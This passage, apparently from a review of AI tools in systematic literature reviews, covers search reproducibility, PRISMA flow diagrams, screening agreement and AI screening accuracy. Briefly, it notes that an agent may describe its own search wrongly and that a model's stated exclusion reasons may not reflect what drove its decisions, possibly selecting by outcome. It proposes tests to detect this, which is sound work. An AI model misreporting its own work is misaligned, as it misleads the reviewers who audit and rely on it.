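The remedy is to have software recompute every total from the decision log, and never copy a number from an agent's summary. Cruz and colleagues added this rule to the instructions for release 0.5, and in Run 1, where the conductor followed it at every step, the curation files agreed. Run 1 also used a stronger model (Claude Opus 5.5 instead of Sonnet 4.6), so the rule may not fully explain the agreement. Recounting cannot recover records that never reached the log. For those, Cruz and colleagues propose a conventional program that fetches every page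 of results and saves every record.

Totals can also differ for legitimate reasons. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a similar system, printed a diagram running from 3,000 records to 1,341 included studies. One of its screens shows 1,701 papers passing screening and another shows 1,705, because a researcher reinstated four after the first total was saved. A timestamped log would let a reader reconcile the two totals.

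Cruz and colleagues also assessed how well PARIS supports each of PRISMA's 27 items.

| Support | Items |
|---|---|
| Full (8) | Rationale, objectives, eligibility criteria, information sources, search strategy, study selection, study characteristics, discussion |
| Partial (11) | Title, abstract, selection process, data collection, data items, synthesis methods, results of individual studies, results of syntheses, registration and protocol, competing interests, availability of data |
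| None (8) | Risk-of-bias methods and results, effect measures, reporting-bias methods and results, certainty methods and results, funding |

These ratings are based on the agents' written instructions rather than their actions. Study selection is rated fully supported, although Run 1's diagram lacked two boxes and Run 2's counts disagreed. The developers also audited their own system, and the model that conducted Run 1 wrote the description of it. They promised to release the files from both runs but had not done so when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not yet repeat the audit. Still, developers have little reason to invent failures like these, and the list of them is the most useful part of the paper.

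### Flow diagrams in commercial products

Consensus, a search tool for academic papers, displays a diagram resembling PRISMA's in its Deep Search mode. Tay (2025) examined one of these diagrams from a librarian's point of view in *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus*. The tool ran 20 queries that returned 1,004 hits, and citation searching added 43, for a total of 1,047. It removed 333 that were duplicates or lacked an abstract, leaving 714, and another 141 for "low semantic relevance", leaving 573. It then selected the top 50.

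The sums are correct, but the last step has no counterpart in a systematic review, which includes every study that meets its criteria. Consensus dropped 523 papers that had passed its filters because they ranked below fiftieth, and it does not disclose how the final ranking works. The limit of 50 is built into the product. In Medmastery's *How to use Consensus to do a medical research review (FAST!)*, Consensus identified 1,026 papers on social media and teenagers' mental health, classed 393 as eligible and again included 50. Someone used to PRISMA diagrams might assume that the other 343 had failed a test of relevance or quality.

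Elicit, which sells software for systematic reviews, exports a PRISMA diagram with each report and records a reason and supporting quotations for every screening decision. According to its help pages, the final report covers the 80 papers with the highest screening scores by default. Customers can raise this limit to 135 on one subscription plan and 200 on the more expensive ones, so a customer's plan can affect which eligible papers reach the synthesis. Such a cut-off is reasonable for a quick overview, but the diagram should show it in a separate box, with the number of papers it removed and the score of the last one included.

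Vendors make strong claims about the source of their numbers. In *Run rigorous, auditable systematic reviews with PRISMA reporting*, Paperguide promises a diagram generated "from your actual counts", which is the right method if the product works as advertised. Independent checks are much rarer. Tay came closest by repeating a Consensus Deep Search on the same question minutes apart. The rankings changed slightly, but the top ten to 20 papers mostly stayed the same. Tay used the totals that Consensus displayed, so the test could not show whether they were correct. To check them, an outsider would need a list of the 997 hits that did not make the final 50, with the step at which each was dropped.

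## Can anyone rerun a reported search?

A flow diagram starts with the number of records found. To check that number, a reader has to rerun the search and see whether it returns about as many. Van Boven and colleagues printed their full query for one of the three databases they searched, so a reader could at least try that one. Librarians who have tried to repeat published searches have mostly failed, even though reviewers often describe their methods as repeatable.

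### A search line by line

Most database searches are Boolean, meaning they combine terms with AND (a record must match both), OR (either will do) and NOT (remove these). *PRESS Peer Review of Electronic Search Strategies* (McGowan, Sampson and colleagues, 2016) includes a short example with deliberate mistakes. The example is a search of MEDLINE, a large index of medical journals, on how effective and safe acetaminophen (paracetamol) is for migraine.

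| Line | Search | Records | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acetaminophen/ | 15,078 | Articles labelled as about acetaminophen |
| 2 | Analgesics/ | 38,415 | Articles labelled as about painkillers |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 52,368 | Articles in either group |
| 4 | Migraine Disorders/ | 21,542 | Articles labelled as about migraine |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | 1,216 | Articles about painkillers and migraine |
| 6 | Animals/ and Humans/ | 1,584,813 | Articles labelled as about both animals and humans |
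| 7 | 4 not 6 | 20,602 | Line 4 without line 6 |
| 8 | random*.mp. | 922,322 | Articles with a word that begins with "random" |
| 9 | 7 and 8 | 2,116 | The final result |

A slash marks a subject heading, a label the database's indexers attach to an article. The worst mistake is in line 7, which starts from line 4 instead of line 5. From that line on, the search no longer covers acetaminophen, and the 2,116 records are about migraine in general. Line 6 should read "Animals/ not Humans/", to remove research on animals alone. As written, it removes 940 migraine articles that concern both humans and animals. Line 8 limits the search to randomised studies, although the question doesn't require that. Line 2 is too broad. Line 4 leaves out the narrower headings for types of migraine. Lines 1 and 4 don't search titles and abstracts for the words themselves, so the search misses articles that lack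 the right heading.

Even the published correction contains a mistake. It says line 7 should have "5 rather than 6", but the number that needs to change is the 4. Errors like these are easy to make and hard to see, and a reader told only that the reviewers "searched MEDLINE for acetaminophen and migraine" could not find any of them.

### PRISMA-S and PRESS

PRISMA 2020 asks for the full search strategy but gives little detail on what that includes. Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021) supply that detail in *PRISMA-S*, a separate checklist of 16 items. They started with 405 candidate items from 61 sources and reduced them through three survey rounds, a conference and public comment. Of the 163 experts they invited, 52 answered the first survey and 35 completed all three rounds.

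| Part | Items | What the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and methods | 1–7 | Each database and its platform; databases searched together; study registers; websites and other sources browsed; citation searching; people contacted; any other method |
| Search strategies | 8–13 | The full search for every source, exactly as run; limits such as date or language; published filters; searches reused from earlier reviews; how the team updated the search; the date of the last search |
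| Peer review | 14 | Whether another searcher checked the strategy |
| Managing records | 15–16 | The number of records from each source; how the team removed duplicates |

The platform is the system through which someone searches a database. MEDLINE is available on at least ten platforms, and because each has its own search rules, the same terms can return different records. A later searcher can use the date to exclude newer records and search the same part of the database. They can also compare their count for each source with the reported one. A very different count suggests a mistake in the published search or a large change in the database.

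The checklist also covers searches that nobody can repeat exactly. Its example for a Google search is a review that reported the date, the address, the search terms and how many results the reviewers screened (the first five pages, or 50 results). PubMed has a feature that finds articles similar to a given one, but outsiders cannot fully inspect how it works. Reviewers who use such a feature should name it and cite the articles they started from, even though someone else may get different results.

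PRISMA-S covers only reporting, so a team could paste in the faulty migraine search and comply in full. PRESS is a procedure for catching such faults before the team runs the search. The searcher sends a draft and the research question to a second searcher, usually a librarian. The second searcher checks that the search matches the question, combines terms correctly, uses the right subject headings, includes synonyms and variant spellings, has no errors in spelling, syntax or line numbers, and uses only justified limits. The migraine search has a mistake of each kind. McGowan and colleagues allow five working days for the check and recommend checking the search for the main database before anyone adapts it for the others.

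In a longer report on the guideline, McGowan and colleagues describe a study by Spry and colleagues of 47 searches for rapid reviews. In 20 of them (43%), the version revised after peer review found relevant articles that the draft had missed. A later study sampled 200 rapid reviews. According to Duffy and Lefebvre, in *Spry 2018 J Clin Epidemiol*, peer review added records to 75% of the searches investigated, and 4% of the added records reached the final reports. That is a higher yield than van Boven and colleagues got, with four new trials from 3,625 records (about 0.1%). But all the rapid reviews dated from 2009, their authors had written the searches quickly, and the revisions may have lost some relevant records.

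Searches need to be peer reviewed early. McGowan and colleagues describe another study, of 25 review protocols, in which 97% of the searchers changed nothing in response to the comments. Most had already run their searches, and many had finished the whole review. *How knowledge translation interventions involving health policy decision makers are evaluated*, which had a late PRESS check, states that the check does not validate the completed searches. A trial of librarians as journal peer reviewers tested an even later check, on finished manuscripts. Lefebvre and Duffy (2021), in *Peer review of searches for studies for health technology assessments*, recommend peer review of searches but concede that there is little empirical evidence that it works. The concession carries some weight because Lefebvre helped write PRESS.

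### An attempt to rerun 453 searches

Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, randomly sampled 100 systematic reviews indexed in MEDLINE in November 2021. The reviews reported 453 database searches. The team checked each search against the six PRISMA-S items that apply to any database search, then tried to rerun it.

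A search counted as reproducible if it satisfied all six items, ran in the named database and platform without editing, and returned a number of results within 10% of the original. A review counted as reproducible only if all its database searches did.

Only 22 of the 453 searches (4.9%) satisfied all six items. Review teams gave the exact date for 23% of the searches, fully stated the limits for 22%, and printed the complete strategy for 29%. They named both the database and the platform for 47%, and gave the number of results for 50%. The sixth item, on whether they had searched several databases at once, was satisfied for 81%, mainly because it usually didn't apply. By contrast, 99 of the 100 reviews had a PRISMA flow diagram. Twenty-three of the reviews had no search strategy at all, so their readers could usually see how many records a team had found but not what it had searched for.

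| What happened to the search | Number |
|---|---|
| Too little detail to attempt | 146 |
| Excluded, or the team had no access to the database | 16 |
| Would not run | 17 |
| Ran only after an expert had filled gaps or fixed errors | 142 |
| Ran, but the review gave no count to compare | 44 |
| Ran, and the count differed by more than 10% | 41 |
| Ran, and the count was within 10% | 47 |
| Total | 453 |

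The last group is 10.4% of the total, and three of its searches matched the original count exactly. Six searches differed from the original count by more than 1,000%. Only one review met the full definition for every database. Changing the 10% limit would have made little difference, since no review would have passed at 5% and only two would have passed at 50%.

The 10.4% figure is a share of all 453 searches, including the majority that the team could not run and compare. Of the 88 that it could, 47 (53%) came within 10% of the original count. Poor reporting therefore accounts for most of the failures, but nearly half of the well-reported searches still gave a count that differed by more than 10%.

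A matching count is also weak evidence that two searches found the same records. A search that returned 1,000 records in 2021 and 1,000 today could have returned two entirely different sets. In practice the sets would overlap heavily if the query and database were the same, but indexers relabel articles, and correcting a single bracket in the query can replace one group of records with another. Rethlefsen and colleagues did not compare the records or check whether a rerun would have found the studies in the review. They also found errors in ten of the 16 searches that met all their conditions for reproducibility.

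The study may have been a little early, since PRISMA-S was in its first year and many of the reviewers had probably never heard of it. Older guidelines had already called for a repeatable search, though. Two members of the team had helped write PRISMA-S, which gave them an interest in showing a need for it, but the data and screenshots for every attempt are public.

### Do better reports give better matches?

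*Reproducibility of Search Strategies Is Poor in Systematic Reviews* (Koffel and Rethlefsen, 2016), an earlier study, suggests that the problem is old. It examined 272 reviews from 2012 in leading journals of paediatrics, surgery and cardiology. Of these, 22% had at least one reproducible search and 13% had one for every database. These figures are higher than the 1% in the later study because the test was easier. Koffel and Rethlefsen checked whether a review gave the database, the years covered, the limits and the complete search, without running the searches. In paediatrics, 42% of reviews had at least one reproducible search, compared with 11% in surgery. After adjusting for field, they found no significant link between reproducibility and whether a review mentioned a reporting guideline, included a PRISMA flow diagram or involved a librarian.

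Expert involvement does not guarantee a reproducible search elsewhere either. *Reliability and reproducibility of systematic reviews informing the 2020–2025 Dietary Guidelines* covers eight American reviews, each with two information specialists among its authors. All eight satisfied only ten of the 16 PRISMA-S items, and none gave the number of records from each database. *The case of the disappearing librarians* found that all 209 reviews it examined had a flow diagram and 78% had a reproducible search. That percentage is far higher than in the other samples, though the studies define reproducibility differently.

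Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, tested whether well-reported searches could be replicated. From 300 reviews they chose ten that gave full search strategies, counts and data. Two information specialists, each with more than 25 years' experience, independently reran the searches. They could run 45 of 46. Of the 43 searches with an original count, one specialist's count differed from the original by more than 10% in 25 (58%) and the other's in 21 (49%). The specialists' counts differed from each other by more than 10% in 14 of 45 searches. They attributed most of the discrepancies to syntax errors, undisclosed limits and fields, and differences between platforms.

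So a completely reported search can be rerun, and the number of records then matches about half the time. The mismatches matter only if the missing or extra records would have changed the review's answer. Hamilton and colleagues also repeated each review's first meta-analysis, and conclude that inconsistencies seldom changed the pooled result meaningfully. Only one of the ten repeats gained or lost statistical significance, because the replicators had wrongly excluded a study. But the replicators worked from the articles that the original reviewers had included or listed as excluded, not from the results of the new searches. The study therefore shows that repeating the screening and data extraction rarely changed the answer, but it did not test whether a different search would have.

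### Why AI searches vary

An AI search has all these problems and several others. In *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, Kudelka (2026) tested four widely available AI tools in 16 runs, some with an ordinary-language prompt and others with a Boolean query. Kudelka checked whether the identifiers and bibliographic details were correct for up to 20 records from each run, and compared those records with a set that a librarian had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

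With ordinary-language prompts, the tools often returned too few records and repeatedly got details wrong, and their results overlapped little with the librarian's set. Boolean queries helped the tools complete their runs and increased the share of records that Kudelka could check, but the results still changed from one run to the next. A tool can therefore return a different set of 20 papers on each run even when every paper is real and correctly described. The test averaged only two runs for each combination of tool and query type, so it can show that results vary but can't reliably show which tool varies most. Tay's repeated search in Consensus suggests that some tools give fairly stable results over a few minutes.

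One cause is the way a language model produces text. It calculates probabilities for the next word or part of a word and usually draws one at random. An agent given the same question about asthma twice might search for "mattress covers asthma trial" the first time and "dust mite bedding randomised" the second. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. Tay notes that some variation often remains even at zero, apparently because of rounding errors and the way computers divide up the calculation.

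The search engine may also run a different query from the one the user types. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Keywords are not dead but discovery is no longer just search* (2026) describes how many systems quietly break a question into weighted keywords, names and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. EBSCOhost, a library search platform, uses a simpler method. As Tay explains, a language model turns the question into a Boolean query, which EBSCOhost runs on its conventional search system. If a user can see and save that query, another person can rerun it, although the model might write a different one next time.

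Ranking by meaning also makes a search harder to rerun. In a common version, the system turns the query into a vector **q** and each document into a vector **d**, scores each match by the cosine of the angle between them, **q**·**d** / (|**q**||**d**|), and returns the documents with the highest scores. This is useful because a paper on "impermeable bedding" can rank highly for "mattress covers" without containing either word. But the scores depend on the model that made the vectors, so they can all change when a company replaces that model.

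The index changes too. If a database adds one new article, a Boolean search gains at most one record, and a date limit will remove it. In a list of the top ten, a new article that ranks third pushes out the old tenth result. On the open web, pages also change or disappear, and a search engine may adjust its results to the user or location.

In a deep research agent these differences accumulate, because each query depends on what the agent has just read. If an agent runs 12 queries in a row and each has a 90% chance of matching the original run, the chance that the whole run repeats is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

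### Repeatable and traceable searches

Making an AI search traceable, so that someone can find out what it did when it produced the answer, is more achievable than making it repeatable. It would be unreasonable to expect an AI search to return the same results each time it is run, and the record of human reviewers suggests that few of them could meet that standard either. A web search from last March may be impossible to repeat, but if the software saved the results, an auditor can still see exactly which ones the agent received.

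PRISMA-S is designed mostly to help people repeat a search. It makes uploading the full list of retrieved records optional. For an AI search, that list is essential because it may not be recoverable later.

| What to save | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|
| The exact query sent to the search engine, after any rewriting | Whether the wording left out important terms or favoured one answer |
| The date and time of each query and page visit | What was available then, and what the agent had already read when it chose the next query |
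| The search tool, the index behind it, its version and its settings | What the search could have found, and whether filters or a cut-off removed results |
| All results in their original order, with titles, addresses and snippets | Which results the agent passed over, including those ranked above the ones it opened |
| A copy of each page as the agent received it | Whether the page supported the answer at that time, and whether the agent got the full text or only part |

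An auditor could use the fourth item to see which 60 results went unopened in the earlier mattress-cover example, which gave only their number. A librarian could use the first to apply several of the PRESS checks to an agent's queries. A query such as "mattress covers reduce asthma symptoms" is likely to favour trials in which the covers helped.

Some people already keep part of such a record. The *S01 — Academic Prompt Frameworks Search Log (2026)*, on a personal website, gives the tool, the full query, the date and the number of results (ten, with three selected and seven rejected), along with a reason for each selection. But it names the tool only as "WebSearch", which does not identify the index, and it does not give the time. Software could easily fill these gaps. Saved pages are harder to publish because many are under copyright, which is also why PRISMA-S tells reviewers to remove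 abstracts from files before sharing them publicly. A company could keep the copies private, show them to auditors, and publish only a digital fingerprint of each page, which would reveal any later alteration. It also matters who writes the record, because an agent can describe its own search wrongly.

A trace of one run doesn't show whether another run would have reached a different answer. To find out, someone has to run the question several times and compare the sources. A simple measure of overlap is the number of sources two runs share, divided by the number of distinct sources they used between them. If two runs each cite eight trials and share four, the overlap is 4/12, or 33%. Low overlap isn't necessarily a fault, since there may be many good sources to choose from. But if the runs disagree about whether mattress covers work, the user should know that before relying on either, and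 the two traces would help show where they diverged.

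## Do second screeners and lists of excluded studies catch wrong exclusions?

A saved search shows which records a reviewer or an agent passed over, but not whether any of them belonged in the answer. Wrong exclusions are harder to notice than wrong inclusions because reviewers read the full text of everything they keep at the first stage and seldom look again at what they discarded. The two main safeguards are to have two people screen each record and to name the studies that nearly qualified in the finished review, so that readers can object to their exclusion.

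### Two screeners and Cohen's kappa

In dual independent screening, two people apply the same criteria to the same records without seeing each other's decisions. Many teams begin with a practice batch. In an example that Page and colleagues reprint, three researchers each judged the first 100 records and discussed their differences, then worked in pairs. When two screeners disagree, they usually discuss the record, and a third person decides if they can't agree. At the abstract stage, they can also keep any record that either of them wants to keep and decide after reading the full text.

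Disputed records are worth this effort. In *Identification of randomized controlled trials in systematic reviews* (2002), 22% of the records on which two screeners disagreed turned out to be eligible, compared with 81% of those both considered relevant. Under PRISMA, authors should therefore report how they resolved disagreements and, if they used software, whether it excluded records on its own or only double-checked people's decisions.

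Reviewers often report agreement between two screeners as Cohen's kappa, κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of records on which they agreed and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, the survey that had not kept its screening records, one author did all the original screening. Four months later, that author and two co-authors independently screened 37 records from a repeat of the search. The published figures imply this table for the first author and one co-author.

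| | Co-author includes | Co-author excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author includes | 21 | 3 | 24 |
| First author excludes | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 37 |

They agreed on 33 of the 37 records, so *p*ₒ is 0.892. If each had included the same number of records at random, they would have agreed on (24/37 × 22/37) + (13/37 × 15/37) = 0.528 of them. Kappa is (0.892 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.77, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

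The correction matters because most records in a search are irrelevant. Van Boven and colleagues discarded 3,590 of their 3,625 dust-mite records at the first stage. Someone who rejected every record without reading it would have agreed with them on 99% of the records but had a kappa of 0.

A high kappa shows that screeners agree, but they can agree on a wrong decision. Thirteen of the 37 records were papers already in the survey. Three of these were rejected by all three screeners, including the author who had originally accepted them. The survey kept the three papers anyway, since one of its categories depends on them. Either the original acceptance or the later unanimous rejection was a mistake, and kappa cannot show which.

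### How many studies one screener misses

The best evidence on what a second screener adds comes from a randomised trial, *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 280 volunteers through Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform. After a training exercise, each volunteer received 100 abstracts on either a drug or a public health topic. The volunteers made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts, about 12 per abstract, and the researchers compared these with the decisions in two published systematic reviews.

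Single screeners had a sensitivity of 86.6%, meaning they missed about 13% of the relevant studies. Pairs had a sensitivity of 97.5% and missed about 3%. However, pairs correctly rejected fewer of the irrelevant records, with a specificity of 68.7% compared with 79.2% for single screeners. With 3,000 irrelevant records, a pair would keep about 315 more of them than a single screener would.

Volunteers may miss more studies than professionals do. Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues (2019), in *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews*, found four evaluations in which nine reviewers did 23 single screenings. The median share of studies missed was 5% (range 0 to 58%). The median was 3% for the six experienced reviewers and 13% for the other three.

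Two of the evaluations also recalculated meta-analyses without the missed studies. The findings changed substantially for three of seven screenings, all by the same less experienced reviewer, who had missed 11 of the 19 studies in one review. The experienced reviewers' omissions made little or no difference. Waffenschmidt and colleagues conclude that one experienced person can reasonably screen alone for a rapid review. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* puts the reduction in screening time from using a single reviewer at about 60%.

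However, three of the four evaluations treated the results of double screening as the correct answers. A study that both screeners had overlooked did not count as relevant, so double screening was bound to look almost perfect. The trial by Gartlehner and colleagues partly avoids this problem because its standard was two reviews written by other people. But a study that those reviewers had wrongly rejected would still have counted as irrelevant.

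### What a second copy of a model adds

If two screeners keep every record that either one selects, they lose a relevant study only when both miss it. Suppose each screener misses a share *p* of the relevant studies, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Together they then miss a share *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The table gives the result when each misses 13%.

| Correlation between the screeners' misses | Relevant studies lost by the pair |
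|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 1 (identical) | 13% |

Gartlehner and colleagues' pairs of volunteers missed 2.5% of the relevant studies. This implies a correlation of only about 0.06 between the two screeners' misses, although the confidence interval allows a correlation closer to 0.3. The two volunteers in a pair seem mostly to have overlooked different studies, which would fit with many of their mistakes being lapses of attention.

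A second copy of the same model is a much weaker check. Suppose a model always misses ten of every 100 relevant studies, because their abstracts leave out a detail or use a term it misreads, and misses another three by chance. A second copy would recover nearly all of the three but none of the ten, so the pair would still lose about 10%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern when small models estimated quantities. A model's repeated answers varied independently around its typical error on each question, so averaging them reduced the random variation but not the typical error.

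Using a different model should help more, but perhaps not by much. In the same experiment, the errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with methods less sensitive to extreme values. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Models newer than GPT-4o will not necessarily make more varied mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models than between weak ones.

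That study also found higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but the experiment with small models found no clear difference within families. Choosing a second model from another developer is still a sensible precaution, since it takes little extra effort. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that the most accurate models form the best combination when their errors are independent. When errors are correlated, adding a weaker model that fails on different records can help more.

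None of these studies measured records missed during screening. The formula above applies to yes-or-no decisions, so a correlation between numerical errors can't be put into it directly. The 10.7% in the table therefore only illustrates what strong correlation would do.

How a team uses the second opinion also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same multiple-choice questions. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A screening rule that sends every disagreement to a person gives that person a chance to recover it, although with 15 models there would be many disagreements to settle.

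*From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching, used such a rule with two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Mistral, neither of which had access to the other's decisions. Disagreements went to people, along with uncertain records and those with no abstract. But a record that both models confidently and wrongly reject is not sent to people under this rule, and the review warns that models' errors may be correlated. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, tested a more cautious arrangement, in which GPT-5 screened full texts alongside two people.

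An agent that searches the web could settle disagreements between screeners with little effort. If one model marks a snippet about mattress covers as relevant and another marks it as irrelevant, the agent can open the page to check.

### AI screening and its reference standards

Cao (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports that otto-SR, a workflow of language models for systematic reviews, screened studies with a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%. A conventional workflow with two human screeners had a sensitivity of 81.7% and a specificity of 98.1%. The humans were graduate-level reviewers, according to Cao's conference abstract.

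Those human pairs missed 18% of the relevant studies, while Gartlehner and colleagues' volunteers, working in pairs, missed under 3%. The two groups screened different records, and Cao's pairs were stricter. They rejected 98.1% of the irrelevant records, compared with 68.7% for the volunteers, and people who keep anything doubtful will miss fewer relevant studies. The pairs' sensitivity of 81.7% is therefore a poor estimate of what two careful people can achieve. Strictness does not explain otto-SR's lead over them, though, since its specificity was almost the same as theirs. Outsiders would struggle to repeat the test with the same system, because otto-SR had not been released as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*.

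A sensitivity figure also depends on who decided which studies were relevant. Cruz and colleagues place otto-SR among the systems tested against human reference standards. With such a standard, an AI that finds a relevant study the humans overlooked is marked wrong.

*Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* reports a test of an AI platform against human screening decisions. Human reviewers screened 160 abstracts and disagreed on 22. Another researcher settled each disagreement, and that decision counted as correct. The platform kept 107 of the 119 abstracts that the humans had included, a sensitivity of 90%. Six of its 29 errors were on disputed abstracts, where its decision may have matched one reviewer's. A fairer test would have people re-examine every record on which the AI and human decisions differ, without knowing which decision was the AI's.

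Other evaluations vary widely.

- *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tried six models on 800 records from 23 Cochrane reviews. The best result for a model was a sensitivity of 100%, against 77.5% for the best human result. But the researchers had used those 800 records to choose their prompts, which flatters the winner. They then tested the best combinations on 119,695 further records.
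- *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* compared three models with human decisions in five reviews. Sensitivity for titles and abstracts ranged from 77% to 100%. Each review had only 20 to 70 eligible studies, so a single miss lowered the figure by between 1.4 and 5 percentage points.
- *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* checked two models against a sample that people had labelled. LLaMA 3.3 kept 67.5% of the relevant records and LLaMA 4 Scout kept 80%. The review concluded that neither should exclude records without human involvement.

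Most of these models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so the figures probably understate what current systems can do. But some causes of error depend little on a model's ability. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) identified seven recurring patterns in the disagreements between models and people in six software engineering reviews, including ambiguous terms in the criteria, too much weight on keywords, and abstracts that omit necessary information. A better model may give keywords less weight, but it cannot read a detail that isn't in the abstract. Waffenschmidt and colleagues suspect that vague questions also cause human screeners to miss studies. In one of their evaluations, which covered three reviews, people missed the fewest studies in the review with the narrowest question.

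AI research systems do not always have a second screener. In PARIS's first run, one model alone decided on the 316 of 388 records that it did not flag as borderline.

### Naming the excluded studies

Under item 16b of PRISMA 2020, authors should cite studies that might appear to meet the inclusion criteria but that they excluded, and explain why. Page and colleagues mean studies that meet most of the criteria, such as a trial with the right patients and treatment but the wrong comparison. They also suggest listing potentially relevant studies whose full text the reviewers could not get, and say reviewers should state contentious exclusions clearly in the report.

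Their example is a review of drug-coated balloons for arteries that have narrowed again inside a stent. It names seven excluded studies. One tested the balloons in arteries without stents, and another compared new patients with a group treated in the past. A specialist who remembers either study can see immediately why it was excluded.

Two papers from 2026 mainly give totals for the papers they excluded. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed advice on how to evaluate AI systems and excluded 48 papers after reading them in full. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* excluded nine.

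| Paper | Reasons for exclusion after full reading |
|---|---|
| *Evaluation Cards* | Too narrow (24); published before 2020 (10); irrelevant (7); not a research paper (6); in Chinese (1) |
| *Toward Safe LLM Agents* | Conference abstract without accessible content (3); about neural networks but not agents' plans (3); language model only incidental (2); repeated data from an included study (1) |

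A reader can't judge the exclusions from "too narrow (24)" alone. Reuel and colleagues say that this judgement was subjective, and that they kept some narrow papers whose advice seemed to apply more generally. They cite three of the 24 as examples, and three of the seven excluded as irrelevant. Their full record of decisions is in an online file, but the paper leaves out the link to preserve anonymity. The file may well satisfy item 16b once readers can open it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* has no such file to publish, and cites item 16b in explaining why.

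When the three screeners repeated the search, they all accepted ten papers that were not in the survey, although all ten had been published before the original search. The survey calls them gaps in that search, but the first screener may have seen some of them and rejected them. Without the missing list, nobody can check. A better query would fix gaps in the search, whereas a second screener might catch wrong rejections.

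*Artificial intelligence and twice-exceptional (2e) learners in educational settings*, a review about gifted pupils who also have a disability, had only one screener. It lists by name the papers that failed on a single criterion. One of these papers proposed a framework for AI tutoring in gifted education, but it had no twice-exceptional pupils and reported no outcomes. Readers who think the rule was too strict can find the paper and reconsider it, which is part of what a second screener would have done.

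A list that names each excluded study also lets readers compare exclusions across studies. Suppose an agent rejects five trials of mattress covers as "too small". A reader with the names can check whether all five had unfavourable results and whether the agent kept any trials of the same size. A rule against small trials, applied evenly, would have removed the tiny trial that narrative reviews of mite control cited most often.

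Item 16b does not normally cover records that reviewers reject on title and abstract, which made up 99% of van Boven and colleagues' exclusions, so even a perfect list could omit most wrong exclusions. Human reviewers would find it tedious to write reasons for thousands of exclusions, but an AI can do so easily, and an auditor could check a sample. This works only if the software keeps every record, which did not happen in PARIS's second run.

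### Reasons written by a model

An AI can give a reason for every exclusion, but that reason may not be what caused the exclusion. Language models write their output in order, so if a model scores a paper 2 and then writes "not a randomised trial", the reason came too late to influence the score. Asking for the reason first allows it to affect the decision but doesn't guarantee that it will. People also rationalise their decisions, and a paper that fails three criteria may be counted under only one of them.

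Developers can test whether a model's stated reason for excluding a paper explains the decision by editing the abstract and running the model again. If the model says it excluded a trial because it was not randomised, they can change only that detail, so that the abstract says it was. If the model still rejects the paper, possibly with a new reason, the first reason was not the whole cause. They can also reverse the trial's result, so that a treatment that helped patients now makes no difference. The result should have no bearing on eligibility, so a model that changes its decision is selecting by outcome, whatever reason it gives. Because a model's decisions can vary by chance, developers would need to repeat these tests over many abstracts.

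A stated reason for exclusion is useful because a reader can check it against the paper, even if nobody knows whether it caused the decision. If the list says that a trial was not randomised but the paper describes randomisation, the exclusion should be checked again. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* recommends having models judge each criterion separately. For a trial of mattress covers, the model would answer whether the patients had asthma, whether their asthma reacted to dust mites and whether the trial was randomised, and quote the words that support each answer. A reader could then see which criterion the trial failed and whether the model had treated missing information as a failure.

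## Can an AI judge how far each study should be trusted?

A trial can meet every selection criterion and still give a wrong answer because of how its researchers ran it, so systematic reviewers also assess each trial's risk of bias. PARIS skips this step, but other AI systems have attempted it, mostly with the tools that Cochrane's reviewers use.

### RoB 2 on an invented trial

Cochrane's current tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials is RoB 2, which replaced an older version in 2019. It assesses one result at a time, because a flaw may distort one outcome of a trial but not another. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool's five domains, each covering one way that bias can enter. In each domain, reviewers answer a series of fairly factual "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no or no information.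 An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

Suppose a trial tests mattress covers on 120 adults whose asthma reacts to dust mites. A central office uses random numbers to assign 60 to covers and 60 to their usual bedding, and reveals each assignment only after the patient has enrolled. There are no dummy covers, so everyone knows who has a cover. After six months, 116 patients (97%) rate their own symptoms, and those with covers report fewer. The researchers follow an analysis plan they published before the trial.

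| Domain | Signalling questions and answers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | Was the order random? Yes. Did it stay hidden until patients enrolled? Yes. Do differences between the groups suggest a problem? No. | Low |
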